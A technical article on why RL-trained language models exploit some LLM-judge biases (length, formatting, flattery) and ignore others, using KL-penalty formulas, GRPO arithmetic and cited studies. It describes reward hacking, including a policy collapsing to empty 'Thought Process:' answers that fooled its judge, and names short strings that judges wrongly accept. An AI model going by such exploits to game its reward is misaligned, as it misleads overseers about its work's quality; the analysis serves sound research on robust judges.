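# Why Trained Policies Exploit Some Judge Biases and Ignore Others: The Role of What the Policy Can Easily Produce

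## How a judge's preferences reach a policy in training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, each receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward. When a task has a checkable answer, a short program can compute the reward. No such program exists for essays or medical advice, so developers often use a second model, the judge, to score them.

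Some judges score long answers above short ones of the same quality, and some accept a stray bracket as the solution to a maths problem. A policy trained on such scores can drift towards whatever the judge overrates while the quality of its work stagnates or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. But a policy may exploit only some of its judge's flaws, and the ones it ignores can include the largest. One explanation is that a flaw matters in training only if the policy can easily produce what the judge overrates.

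The policy π gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). The starting policy, π0, is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

### From a verdict to a reward

Rewards come either from rules, such as a check that the final number is right, or from learned models (Pan, Liang and Lin, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides learned judges into discriminative ones, which map a prompt and a response directly to a number, and generative ones, which write out a verdict, a ranking or a score.

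How a written verdict becomes a reward depends on the task. For a maths problem, the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect", which becomes 1 or 0. Open-ended work usually needs a rubric, a list of what a good response should or should not contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write and weight 7 to 20 rubric items for each prompt in medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each item, and a weighted formula combines the answers into one number between 0 and 1. Items with negative weight describe faults, and a response that has the fault loses reward.

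By the end of this process the judge's whole opinion of an essay is something like 0.72, and the update receives nothing else. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. The update does not separate the two terms, so the choice of judge matters even when the instructions stay the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still made a meaningful difference to the trained policy.

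### One step of GRPO

A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step, the current policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The group has 64 responses in that paper, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and 8 in the runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). The judge scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which measures how far it scored above or below the group's average. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Clipping keeps any single update small.

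If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight and rejects the other seven, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. The advantages are the same if the accepted response is wrong and the judge passed it because of some odd phrase, so training reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would have reinforced a correct solution.

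The algorithm compares responses only within a group, so a judge's bias affects training only when the responses in a group differ in the feature the judge overrates. If all eight responses are the same length, a bias toward length adds the same amount to every score, and the subtraction removes it. A training step also cannot reward a response that the policy did not sample. It can make such a response more likely only as a side effect of reinforcing similar responses.

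### How far the policy has moved

Developers usually want to limit how far training carries a policy from where it began, and the standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is the average, over many responses drawn from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy makes each response than the starting policy did. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

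Suppose the starting policy opens 10% of its responses with a compliment to the user and the trained policy opens 50% that way, with everything else about the responses unchanged. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

Raising the rate of compliments from 10% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.511 nats, and more if training changes other things too. The divergence is asymmetric, so lowering the rate from 50% to 10% gives a minimum of 0.368 nats.

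GRPO's objective can include a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, so a larger β discourages movement away from that policy more strongly. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty limited recent movement rather than total movement since the start of training. For any given β, the policy that best trades reward against divergence has an exact formula, which multiplies a response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

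Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty, but training for 300 steps at a small learning rate limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, which amounts to an implicit KL budget. DeepSeek's developers also limited training on a learned model of human preferences, because they had found that longer training on it may lead to reward hacking. They used those rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

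### Judge biases and how auditors measure them

A judge is biased, in the sense of Zhou and colleagues, when its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays the same. They keep bias apart from plain error. A judge that passes 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot do the sum has made a mistake, but no feature of the answer's presentation brought the mistake on. The common biases are these:

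- Position: when a judge compares two answers, one of them gains from standing first (or, with some judges, last).
- Length: a longer answer scores higher at equal or lower quality.
- Format: headings, bold type and a neat layout raise the score.
- Flattery: the judge overrates responses that agree with the user or compliment them.
- Self-praise: the response calls itself excellent, or thorough, or correct, and its score goes up.
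- Odd strings accepted as correct: a judge that should compare an answer with a reference passes a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

The last kind fits the definition less obviously than the others. But a lone "{" and a bare opener such as "Thought process:" are equally poor answers to a maths problem, so a judge that treats them very differently is responding to something other than quality. Lyu and colleagues found that one recent judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" as correct on 84.7% of 471 problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%.

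Such counts come from a static audit, which measures biases on a fixed set of responses with no policy in training. Auditors change one feature of a response, keep the answer the same, and check whether the judge's output changes. For a judge that gives scores, the size of the bias is the average difference between the scores of the original and edited responses. To test an odd string, auditors submit it as the answer to many problems and count how often the judge accepts it, which gives the judge's false-positive rate for that string.

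Zhou and colleagues ran a large audit of this type on 18 judges and 12 biases, using pairs of responses that people had already ranked. To test style biases, they had Gemini-2.0-Flash remove a feature from the better response and add it to the worse one without changing the content of either. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then checked that the better response was still better, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed. To test position bias, they swapped the order of the two responses. They measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, position flipped 45.8% of correct verdicts, length 41.2%, flattery 26.9% and format 22.4%.

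A flip rate overstates what one response could gain by adopting the feature alone, because the rewriting changes the feature in both responses at once. The quality check also relies on another judge, which has biases of its own. Neither problem much weakens the ranking as a description of Qwen3-8B on those pairs, but the ranking is a much less certain guide to what happens in training.

### The puzzle, and one proposed answer

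An audit ranks biases by the size of their effect, but this ranking may not predict which ones a policy will exploit, because the auditors supply the biased responses. Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote the padded and flattering answers in the audit above, and in the other, Lyu and colleagues gave the judge "{". In training, the policy has to write such responses itself, and it may rarely do so. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their base policy, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found only 19 that belonged to any of 14 known families of judge-fooling answers. At the 256 responses per step of their training runs, that is about one every 36 steps, and the judge might not accept it. Position bias is a more extreme case, because the policy cannot move its response into first place by changing what it writes.

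Lyu and colleagues also recount an earlier finding by Huang and co-workers that the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed static probes at high rates, but the policy trained against it did not exploit it. A policy did exploit a more accurate verifier that was fine-tuned from the same judge. This comparison can't settle whether the explanation lies in the judges or in what the policy can easily produce, because the two judges may accept different strings. It does show that a judge's overall failure rate can wrongly predict whether a policy will exploit it.

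The proposed answer is that the policy doesn't exploit a large bias on a feature it can hardly produce, while a small bias on a feature that already varies among its responses comes to dominate what training changes. Length shows why a small bias might have this effect. Any eight responses to a prompt are likely to differ in length, so a slight preference for length pushes in the same direction in almost every group at every step, whereas a large bonus for "{" has an effect only on the rare occasions when a response contains one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a related warning that the optimisation loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring, but presents it as a reason for running the experiments, not as a result.

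*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, reports that a policy can exploit a verifier's consistent mistake only if it can produce the trigger, the feature of a response that causes the mistake. In one case, a verifier wrongly passed answers with the trigger "python", and training against it reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With the opener "Certainly" as the trigger, the share levelled off at 64.3%. A third false positive occurred only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it because responses with the trigger had too small an advantage. Exploitation therefore also depends on how the judge scores responses, not only on what the policy can produce.

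If "easy to produce" means only that the policy ended up producing the behavior, this explanation is true of every training run and predicts nothing. It needs a measure of ease that researchers can take before training starts, and at least four different quantities are called reachability.

*KL cost* is the divergence, in nats, needed to raise a feature from its starting frequency to a given frequency, such as the 0.511 nats for compliments. *Spread* is the standard deviation, across the starting policy's responses, of a feature that comes in degrees, such as length in words. *Propensity* is the share of the starting policy's sampled responses that show the feature, which was 19 in 174,760 for all the judge-fooling answers combined. Lyu and colleagues multiply a string's propensity by the judge's false-positive rate for it and call the product *exposure*. *Ability* is whether the policy can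 produce the feature when asked.

A model's ability to produce a feature when asked is different from its propensity to produce it unprompted, and an experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference. They added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, and trained Qwen3-4B on the result. When they asked the same model directly for each feature 300 times, it produced blessing phrases in 98.67% of attempts and a prescribed structural format in only 66%. Yet in training on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the policy exploited the format bonus from about step 301 and never exploited the blessing bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessings were too rare in responses to such tasks for the policy to discover the bonus during training.

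## What it costs a policy to adopt a rare feature

Training can fail to make a policy adopt a rare feature, as happened with the blessings in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. How rare the feature must be for this to happen depends on the size of the bonus and how far training lets the policy move. For a policy under a KL penalty, an exact formula relates these three quantities.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

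Suppose training maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of the responses π writes and β is the price of each nat of divergence. If π could be any distribution over responses at all, the best choice would be

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

The divisor Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and it equals the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Put π* into the definition of the KL divergence, rearrange, and the objective becomes

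J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. KL(π‖π*) is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so J is largest there. Physicists call π* the Boltzmann distribution, and according to Dymetman, the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

Some developers cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the solution has the same form, with β set to whatever value makes the divergence equal the cap. A KL budget can therefore be given as a β or as a number of nats, and each determines the other for a given judge and starting policy.

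In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write the formula in terms of ratios. For any two responses to a prompt, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(reward difference / β). If one response scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.1 and 22,000 when β = 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues were worried about false positives in models that score single steps of reasoning, because the exponential can turn a small undeserved bonus into a very large change in probability.

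### A feature with a fixed bonus

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a particular phrase. The starting policy shows it in a share p of its responses, and the judge adds a bonus b whenever it appears. Assume for now that the rest of the score has nothing to do with the feature. Add up π* over all the responses with the feature, do the same for all those without it, and divide. Everything except the bonus cancels:

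odds of the feature under π* = p/(1−p) · exp(b/β)

Taking logarithms, the log-odds of the feature rise by b/β, wherever they started. The feature becomes the majority behaviour when its log-odds pass zero, which requires

b > β · ln((1−p)/p)

For a rare feature, the right-hand side is close to β·ln(1/p). This grows only logarithmically with rarity, so a feature a thousand times rarer than another needs an extra bonus of 6.9β to become as common. At β = 0.1 that bonus is 0.69, most of the range of a judge that scores between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01 it is 0.07, so rarity does little to keep the policy from adopting the feature.

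The divergence needed to lift the feature from p to a new share q is

q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p))

which is the calculation that gave 0.511 nats for raising compliments from 10% to 50%. As q approaches 1, the cost approaches ln(1/p). Making the compliments universal would take 2.3 nats. A phrase that starts at one in a million would take 13.8. The exponential of the cost, 1/p, is also the average number of responses one has to sample from the starting policy to see the feature once.

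Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives these expressions for a verifier that outputs yes or no, and warns that the effect of a given β depends on the starting policy. Bringing a rewarded property to 90% of responses requires a b/β of 4.4 if the property starts at 10%, but 2.2 if it starts at 50%. Two labs that report the same β, and even the same judge, may therefore have given their policies quite different amounts of room to adopt a rewarded property.

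### Two features under different budgets

Suppose a judge has two biases. It adds 0.5 to the score of any response that contains a certain odd phrase, which the starting policy writes once in a million responses. It also adds 0.1 to the score of any response that ends with a summary, which the starting policy does 30% of the time. A static audit would rank the phrase far above the summary.

At β = 0.1, the phrase's odds grow by a factor of e^5, about 148, which raises its probability to only 0.00015. The summary's odds grow by a factor of only 2.7, but its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54. Anyone inspecting the trained policy would see that it had learned to write summaries, but would see no sign of the larger bias toward the phrase. At β = 0.03, both features have probabilities above 0.9, and the phrase is more likely than the summary.

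| β | Share with the odd phrase (bonus 0.5, starts at 0.000001) | Share with a summary (bonus 0.1, starts at 0.30) | Total KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 13.7 |
| 0.02 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 14.9 |

The order flips where the two log-odds are equal. The phrase's bonus is 0.4 larger, but its log-odds start 12.97 lower, so the order flips at β = 0.4/12.97, or about 0.031. At that β, both features have a probability of about 0.92.

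Policies therefore exploit what they can easily produce, and leave larger biases alone, only while their KL divergence from the starting policy is small enough. While β is large, the starting frequencies decide which features the policy favors. As β shrinks, b/β outweighs any fixed difference in starting frequency, and the bonuses decide instead, as expected from the audit. In this example, that change requires about 13 nats of divergence, nearly all of it from adopting the phrase, whereas the summary reaches a majority of outputs after about a tenth of a nat. Whether real runs diverge that far by the time exploitation begins has to be measured.

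Under a tight budget, the phrase adds almost nothing to the objective. From the expression for J, training can gain at most β·ln(1 + p·(exp(b/β) − 1)) by adopting a feature. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the general form of this identity to measure how far any other policy falls short of the maximum. At β = 0.1, the maximum gain is 0.042 for the summary and 0.000015 for the phrase, nearly 3,000 times less. At β = 0.03, the phrase has the larger maximum gain, 0.087 compared with 0.066 for the summary.

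A run can also cross over at a fixed β if its developers repeatedly reset the reference policy, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did. If training reached the optimum before each reset, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds would give the same policy as one round at β/k. Four rounds at β = 0.1 would then be equivalent to one round at β = 0.025, which is past the crossover. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, so a real run at β = 0.1 would need at least four rounds to cross over.

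### What a string costs

The logarithm matters most for odd strings, because a string's probability shrinks with every token (a word or word piece). Making a string universal requires a KL divergence from the starting policy equal to the sum of −ln(probability) over the string's tokens, each given the text before it. For twenty tokens with a probability of one in 10,000 each, that is 20 × 9.2 = 184 nats. For an opener that the starting policy uses in 1% of its responses, it is 4.6 nats. Even if the judge gave the full mark of 1 for either and 0 for everything else, the long string would appear in most responses only with β below about 0.005, and the opener with β below about 0.22.

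The best-known short strings that fool judges came out of a training run. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each answer against a reference answer. The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses were just "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

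Zhao and colleagues afterwards ran a static audit, testing ten short strings on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. It accepted the Chinese word for "solution" on 68% to 89%, and at a higher rate than "Thought process:" on three of the five sets. It accepted a bare colon on 49% to 91%. Yet the 13 outputs that Zhao and colleagues list for the collapsed policy, which cover 99% of its responses, are all English openers of the sort a model naturally writes before solving a problem.

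That result fits the idea that, when the judge scores several strings about equally well, a policy picks the one that is easiest for it to produce. But it comes from one run, and Zhao and colleagues give no starting frequency for the opener. The audit also used different questions from the training run. Chance could have had some part in the choice too, because once one string becomes more common than the others, it displaces them in the samples.

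"Thought Process:" is easy for the policy to produce as the start of a longer answer, but to make it the whole response the policy has to stop right after it, which a model about to solve a problem would hardly ever do. If 1% of responses began with the opener and one in 10,000 of those stopped there, the empty answer would start at a probability of one in a million. Always giving that answer would then require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, the same as for the odd phrase in the example above. Those two rates are made up, but the known count from Lyu and colleagues gives a similar figure of 9.1 nats for their 14 families of judge-fooling answers together. These divergences are substantial, but a small bonus can offset them if the KL penalty is weak. At the coefficient of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used, a bonus of 0.14 would offset the penalty for 13.8 nats.

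Language models are far less likely to produce the strings that a search program builds to maximise a judge's score. Such programs swap tokens and keep whatever raises the score, regardless of whether a language model would ever write the result, which often looks like gibberish. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for 133-token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2, which is about −10 nats per token, or a probability of roughly one in 24,000 for each token. A policy that wrote the string just 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 in average reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that the policy would gain far more, for the same divergence, by restricting itself to the best one in 600,000 of its ordinary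 responses.

A search for strings that fool a judge can also find ordinary sentences. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for those closest in meaning to the openers they already knew. One of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A policy might well write that sentence unprompted. For studying training, the useful attacks are those a policy already has some chance of producing when training starts. An audit that used only optimised gibberish would be a better test of a judge's exposure to outside attackers than of its exposure during training.

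### When the bonus depends on the rest of the response

The fixed bonus was a simplification. A phrase may help only in certain contexts, and a response that consists of "Thought Process:" forgoes whatever an honest attempt would have earned. In general the odds of the feature under π* are

p/(1−p) · E0[exp(r/β) | feature] / E0[exp(r/β) | no feature]

where E0[ · | feature] is the average over those of the starting policy's responses that have the feature. Multiply the logarithm of the ratio of averages by β and the result is an effective bonus, which can replace b in all the formulas above. Unlike b, it changes with β.

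When β is large, the effective bonus is close to the difference between the average score of responses with the feature and the average score of those without it. Shapira and co-workers found a version of this for flattery. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises it, whether training makes a policy more flattering depends, to a first approximation, on this difference under the starting policy. When β is very small, the effective bonus instead approaches the difference between the best score with the feature and the best score without it. A feature that usually lowers the score can therefore become dominant when β is small, if it occasionally comes with a very high score.

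With a yes-or-no judge, the best score is 1 with or without the feature. As β falls towards zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting policy with every rejected response removed and the relative frequencies of the accepted ones unchanged. An exploit's final share is then its share of the responses that the judge would have accepted from the starting policy, and loosening the budget further does not raise it.

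Suppose 1% of the starting policy's attempts at a problem are an empty answer that the judge always accepts. If half of the honest attempts are correct, the exploit ends up at 2% of responses, but if only one in a thousand is correct, it ends up at 91%. The odd phrase in the earlier example could win at β = 0.03 because its bonus was added to whatever else the response had earned. Rubric scores with many items work roughly this way, but verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" don't, so with them the difficulty of the problem matters as much as the frequency of the exploit.

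Agrawal and colleagues found the same ceiling using a different method, in which a policy writes N responses and keeps one that the judge accepts. As N grows, the share of correct responses approaches c/(c + (1−c)·FPR), where c is the starting policy's true success rate and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate. If c is 30% and FPR is 10%, the limit is 81%. If the judge also rejects some correct answers, the share approaches this limit more slowly, but the limit doesn't change.

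But the filtered model poorly describes the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed. With one empty answer in a million at the start and an honest success rate of 10%, filtering would leave about one empty answer in 100,000 responses, whereas the trained policy wrote almost only empty answers.

The likely reason is that filtering is hard for a policy to learn. To match its own filtered version, it would have to predict, for each problem, which of its attempts will be right. Suppose it can't, and its honest answers stay right half the time throughout training. Then training can only change how often it writes the opener instead. The opener earns 0.9 on average and an honest attempt 0.5, a fixed bonus of 0.4, so the first formula applies again. At β = 0.01 the log-odds rise by 40, from −14 to 26, and the policy writes the opener almost every time. Zhao and colleagues also normalised the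 rewards, and the usual method would have widened this reward gap further.

A policy in training presumably lies somewhere between these two cases. It improves on some problems and not others, and an exploit that works on every problem is easier to learn than a correct answer that differs for each one.

Dymetman built an example of the same tendency that is small enough to compute exactly. The responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepts those whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't ensure a match and can't represent the filtered model. As β falls, its outputs become less varied. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on a single sequence, although six of the nine acceptable sequences contain two different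 tokens. He offers this as an illustration, since the argument is qualitative for real models. If the result holds for them, a KL penalty understates how strongly training favors exploits that are simple and the same for every prompt.

The general formula also explains why a judge can look accurate in testing and still mislead a policy. Testers measure a judge's error on responses that an ordinary model writes, whereas training weights each response by exp(r/β), which favours those the judge overrates. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of simple neural reward models, finds that a small prediction error under the starting policy doesn't by itself ensure that the trained policy will be good. The odd phrase is an extreme case. If the judge's only fault were to overrate one response in a million by 0.5,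 its mean squared error would be 0.00000025, yet at β = 0.03 such responses would make up 95% of the trained policy's output.

None of this requires a training run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the optimal policy by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and weighting each by the exponential of its score. The same weights would give the effective bonus of any feature in the sample, without assuming independence. But a one-in-a-million phrase has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 8,192 responses, so the method will usually miss the exploits that need the largest bonuses.

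### Rewards with heavy tails

Every formula so far requires Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses, to be finite. It always is if the judge's scores have an upper limit. But some reward models can output any real number, and their errors might have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Then Z is infinite for every β, and no best policy exists.

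Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Their construction makes responses with an extreme reward of at least t occur a fraction 1/t of the time, which adds about 1 to the average reward for any t. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare those responses were under the starting policy.

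Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and the policy raises that chance to 1/t. For t = 1,000, the chance rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the divergence is 0.013 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), raising it to 1/t requires a divergence of about 1 nat at t = 1,000, and the divergence stays close to 1 nat as t grows.

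A heavy tail means that bonuses grow faster than the logarithm of rarity, so for any β, some feature is rare and overrated enough to pass the adoption threshold b > β·ln((1−p)/p). A small KL budget then need not prevent exploitation, and the argument that policies neglect rare features fails. In the worst outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, average reward can be arbitrarily high while responses are no better than the starting policy's.

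Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored random token sequences with a small reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and with Starling 7B-alpha, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores of the chat responses were approximately normal, and so light-tailed, as were the small model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing extreme. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33. They tested only two models, and they note that a stronger search might find higher scores. But heavy tails can't occur with judges that answer yes or no, or score from 0 to 1.

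Light-tailed error does not by itself guarantee that loosening the penalty will keep improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues also proved that true quality rises without limit if the error is both light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they doubt that this independence holds in practice. In their counterexample, the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors middling responses that the judge happens to overrate, and quality never gets more than one standard deviation above average. A judge that is fooled by confident padding and rarely sees excellent responses could make errors like these.

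### Training with no KL penalty

Many runs have no penalty. The ones by Lyu and colleagues didn't, and Dymetman cites recent arguments for dropping it as too conservative for models that reason at length. With β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the starting policy. The threshold falls to zero, so any feature with a positive bonus is worth adopting in full, and all distributions over top-scoring responses are equally good. The policy then stays near its starting point only because the run is short and the steps are small.

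In a toy model, the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of a feature, and training follows the gradient of the average reward. The log-odds then rise at a speed of b·q·(1−q), where b is the feature's reward bonus and q is its current share. For a rare feature the speed is nearly b·q, because training reinforces the feature only when it appears. The summary from the earlier example goes from 30% to 90% in about 170 units of training time, while the odd phrase needs about 2 million, even though its bonus is five times as large. The KL penalty for adopting a rare feature grows in proportion to ln(1/p), whereas the training time under plain gradient ascent grows in proportion to 1/p.

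GRPO reduces this somewhat. It rescales scores within each group, so if only one response contains the phrase and the responses would otherwise score the same, that response gets the same advantage whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05. A rare hit therefore counts for more, and the size of the bonus matters less. But the policy still has to write the phrase at least once. In a run like those by Lyu and colleagues, with 76,800 responses, a phrase with a probability of one in a million per response has about a 7% chance of appearing even once.

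For runs this short, the case for neglecting rare features is stronger without a penalty than with one, but it holds only temporarily. In the toy model, the phrase's share stays below one in a thousand for 99.9% of the 2 million units, and the phrase takes over in the remaining 0.1%. A policy that has ignored a large bias through a long run may still exploit it with more training.

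## Why small biases on easily varied features move a policy furthest

The odd phrase and the summary are each either present in a response or absent. Many other features that judges overrate, such as an answer's length or how confident it sounds, come in degrees. How far training shifts the average of such a feature depends on how much responses vary in it before training.

### The covariance rule

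Let f be any feature that comes in degrees, such as length in tokens. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under π*, the best policy for a given KL penalty, the average of f changes by exactly

Cov0(f, exp(r/β)) / Z

RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the judge is a model of human preferences. Z is the divisor in the formula for π*, and Cov0 is the covariance across the starting policy's responses, which is positive when responses with more of the feature tend to score higher. If the scores differ by much less than β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

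Cov0(f, r) / β

Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this β, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.

Now suppose the score rises by w for every extra unit of f, and the rest of the score has nothing to do with f. The covariance is then wσ², where σ is the spread of f. If f also follows a normal distribution under the starting policy, the approximation is exact at every β. The trained policy keeps the same spread and has a new average:

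shift in the average = wσ²/β

KL cost = w²σ²/(2β²)

The shift in a feature grows with the square of its spread σ, so doubling the spread has the same effect as quadrupling the bias w. When the judge rewards several independent features, their contributions to the KL divergence from the starting policy add up, and each feature's share of the total is proportional to (wσ)². The product wσ is the standard deviation that the feature contributes to the scores of the starting policy's responses. Training therefore moves a policy furthest along whichever feature already causes most of the differences between its responses' scores.

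GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so σ has to be the spread within prompts. It doesn't include differences between prompts, such as essays being longer than one-line answers.

### A length bias against an odd phrase

Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which adds 0.5 for the odd phrase and 0.1 for a summary, also adds 0.002 per token. The lengths of the starting policy's answers to a given prompt have a spread of 100 tokens. A feature that is present with probability p has a spread of √(p(1−p)), which is about 0.001 for a phrase that initially appears in one in a million answers.

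| Feature | Effect on the score | Spread | wσ | Share of the KL budget, to first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.002 per token | 100 tokens | 0.2 | 95% |
| Summary (starts at 0.30) | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 5% |
| Odd phrase (starts at 0.000001) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006% |

The phrase's wσ is 400 times smaller than length's, so its share of the budget is 160,000 times smaller. An auditor would rank the phrase as the larger bias, because inserting it raises an answer's score by 0.5, while padding the answer with 50 tokens raises it by 0.1. At β = 0.1, though, the average answer grows by 200 tokens, which uses 2 nats of the budget, while the phrase still appears in fewer than one in 6,000 responses.

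### Where the rule fails

The approximation is worst for the rarest features. At β = 0.1, it predicts that the phrase will appear in 6 responses per million, but the exact share is about 148 per million. At β = 0.03, it predicts 18 per million, but the exact share is 95%. For an all-or-nothing feature, the approximation is reliable only when the bonus is well below β.

The rule's ranking of the features holds under stronger optimisation than its numerical estimates do. The phrase reaches half of all responses at a β of about 0.036, where the formula for length predicts an increase of about 550 tokens and a KL divergence of 15 nats. At 0.002 per token, that increase would add 1.1 to the score, which is more than the whole range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1, so the length bonus must level off before then. Real answer lengths also don't follow a normal distribution. Under strong optimisation,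 the rule overstates the change in length, the graded feature, and understates how common the phrase, the rare feature, becomes.

Rare high scores can also reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose every flattering response scores 1, while one in ten of the other responses scores 3 and the rest score 0. Flattering responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, so flattery grows under a heavy KL penalty. Once the penalty weight β falls below about 1.07, the responses that score 3 gain enough weight to make flattery less common than before training. Shapira and colleagues construct the general case, showing that a shift measured at a small KL budget can have the opposite sign at a large one.

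The last failure matters most in practice. The shares in the table assume independent features, but a feature's covariance with the score also depends on which other features it tends to occur with. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the general formula for normally distributed features. To find the shift in a feature's average, multiply its covariance with each feature in the score by that feature's reward slope, add up the products, and divide by β. A policy can therefore acquire a habit that the judge doesn't reward, if the habit tends to occur with something the judge does reward.

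### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied bold text and lists both in an audit of judges and in a trained policy. For the audit, they removed bold text or lists from responses that used them and had several judges compare the original and edited versions, with 200 pairs per format. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time, counting ties as half.

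They then built deliberately biased reward models. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs, already filtered to remove the formats in question, and added a few pairs that marked the formatted version as better. Bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the data and list pairs equal to 1.4% were enough to make the reward model favour bold in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. By this measure, the two biases are about the same size.

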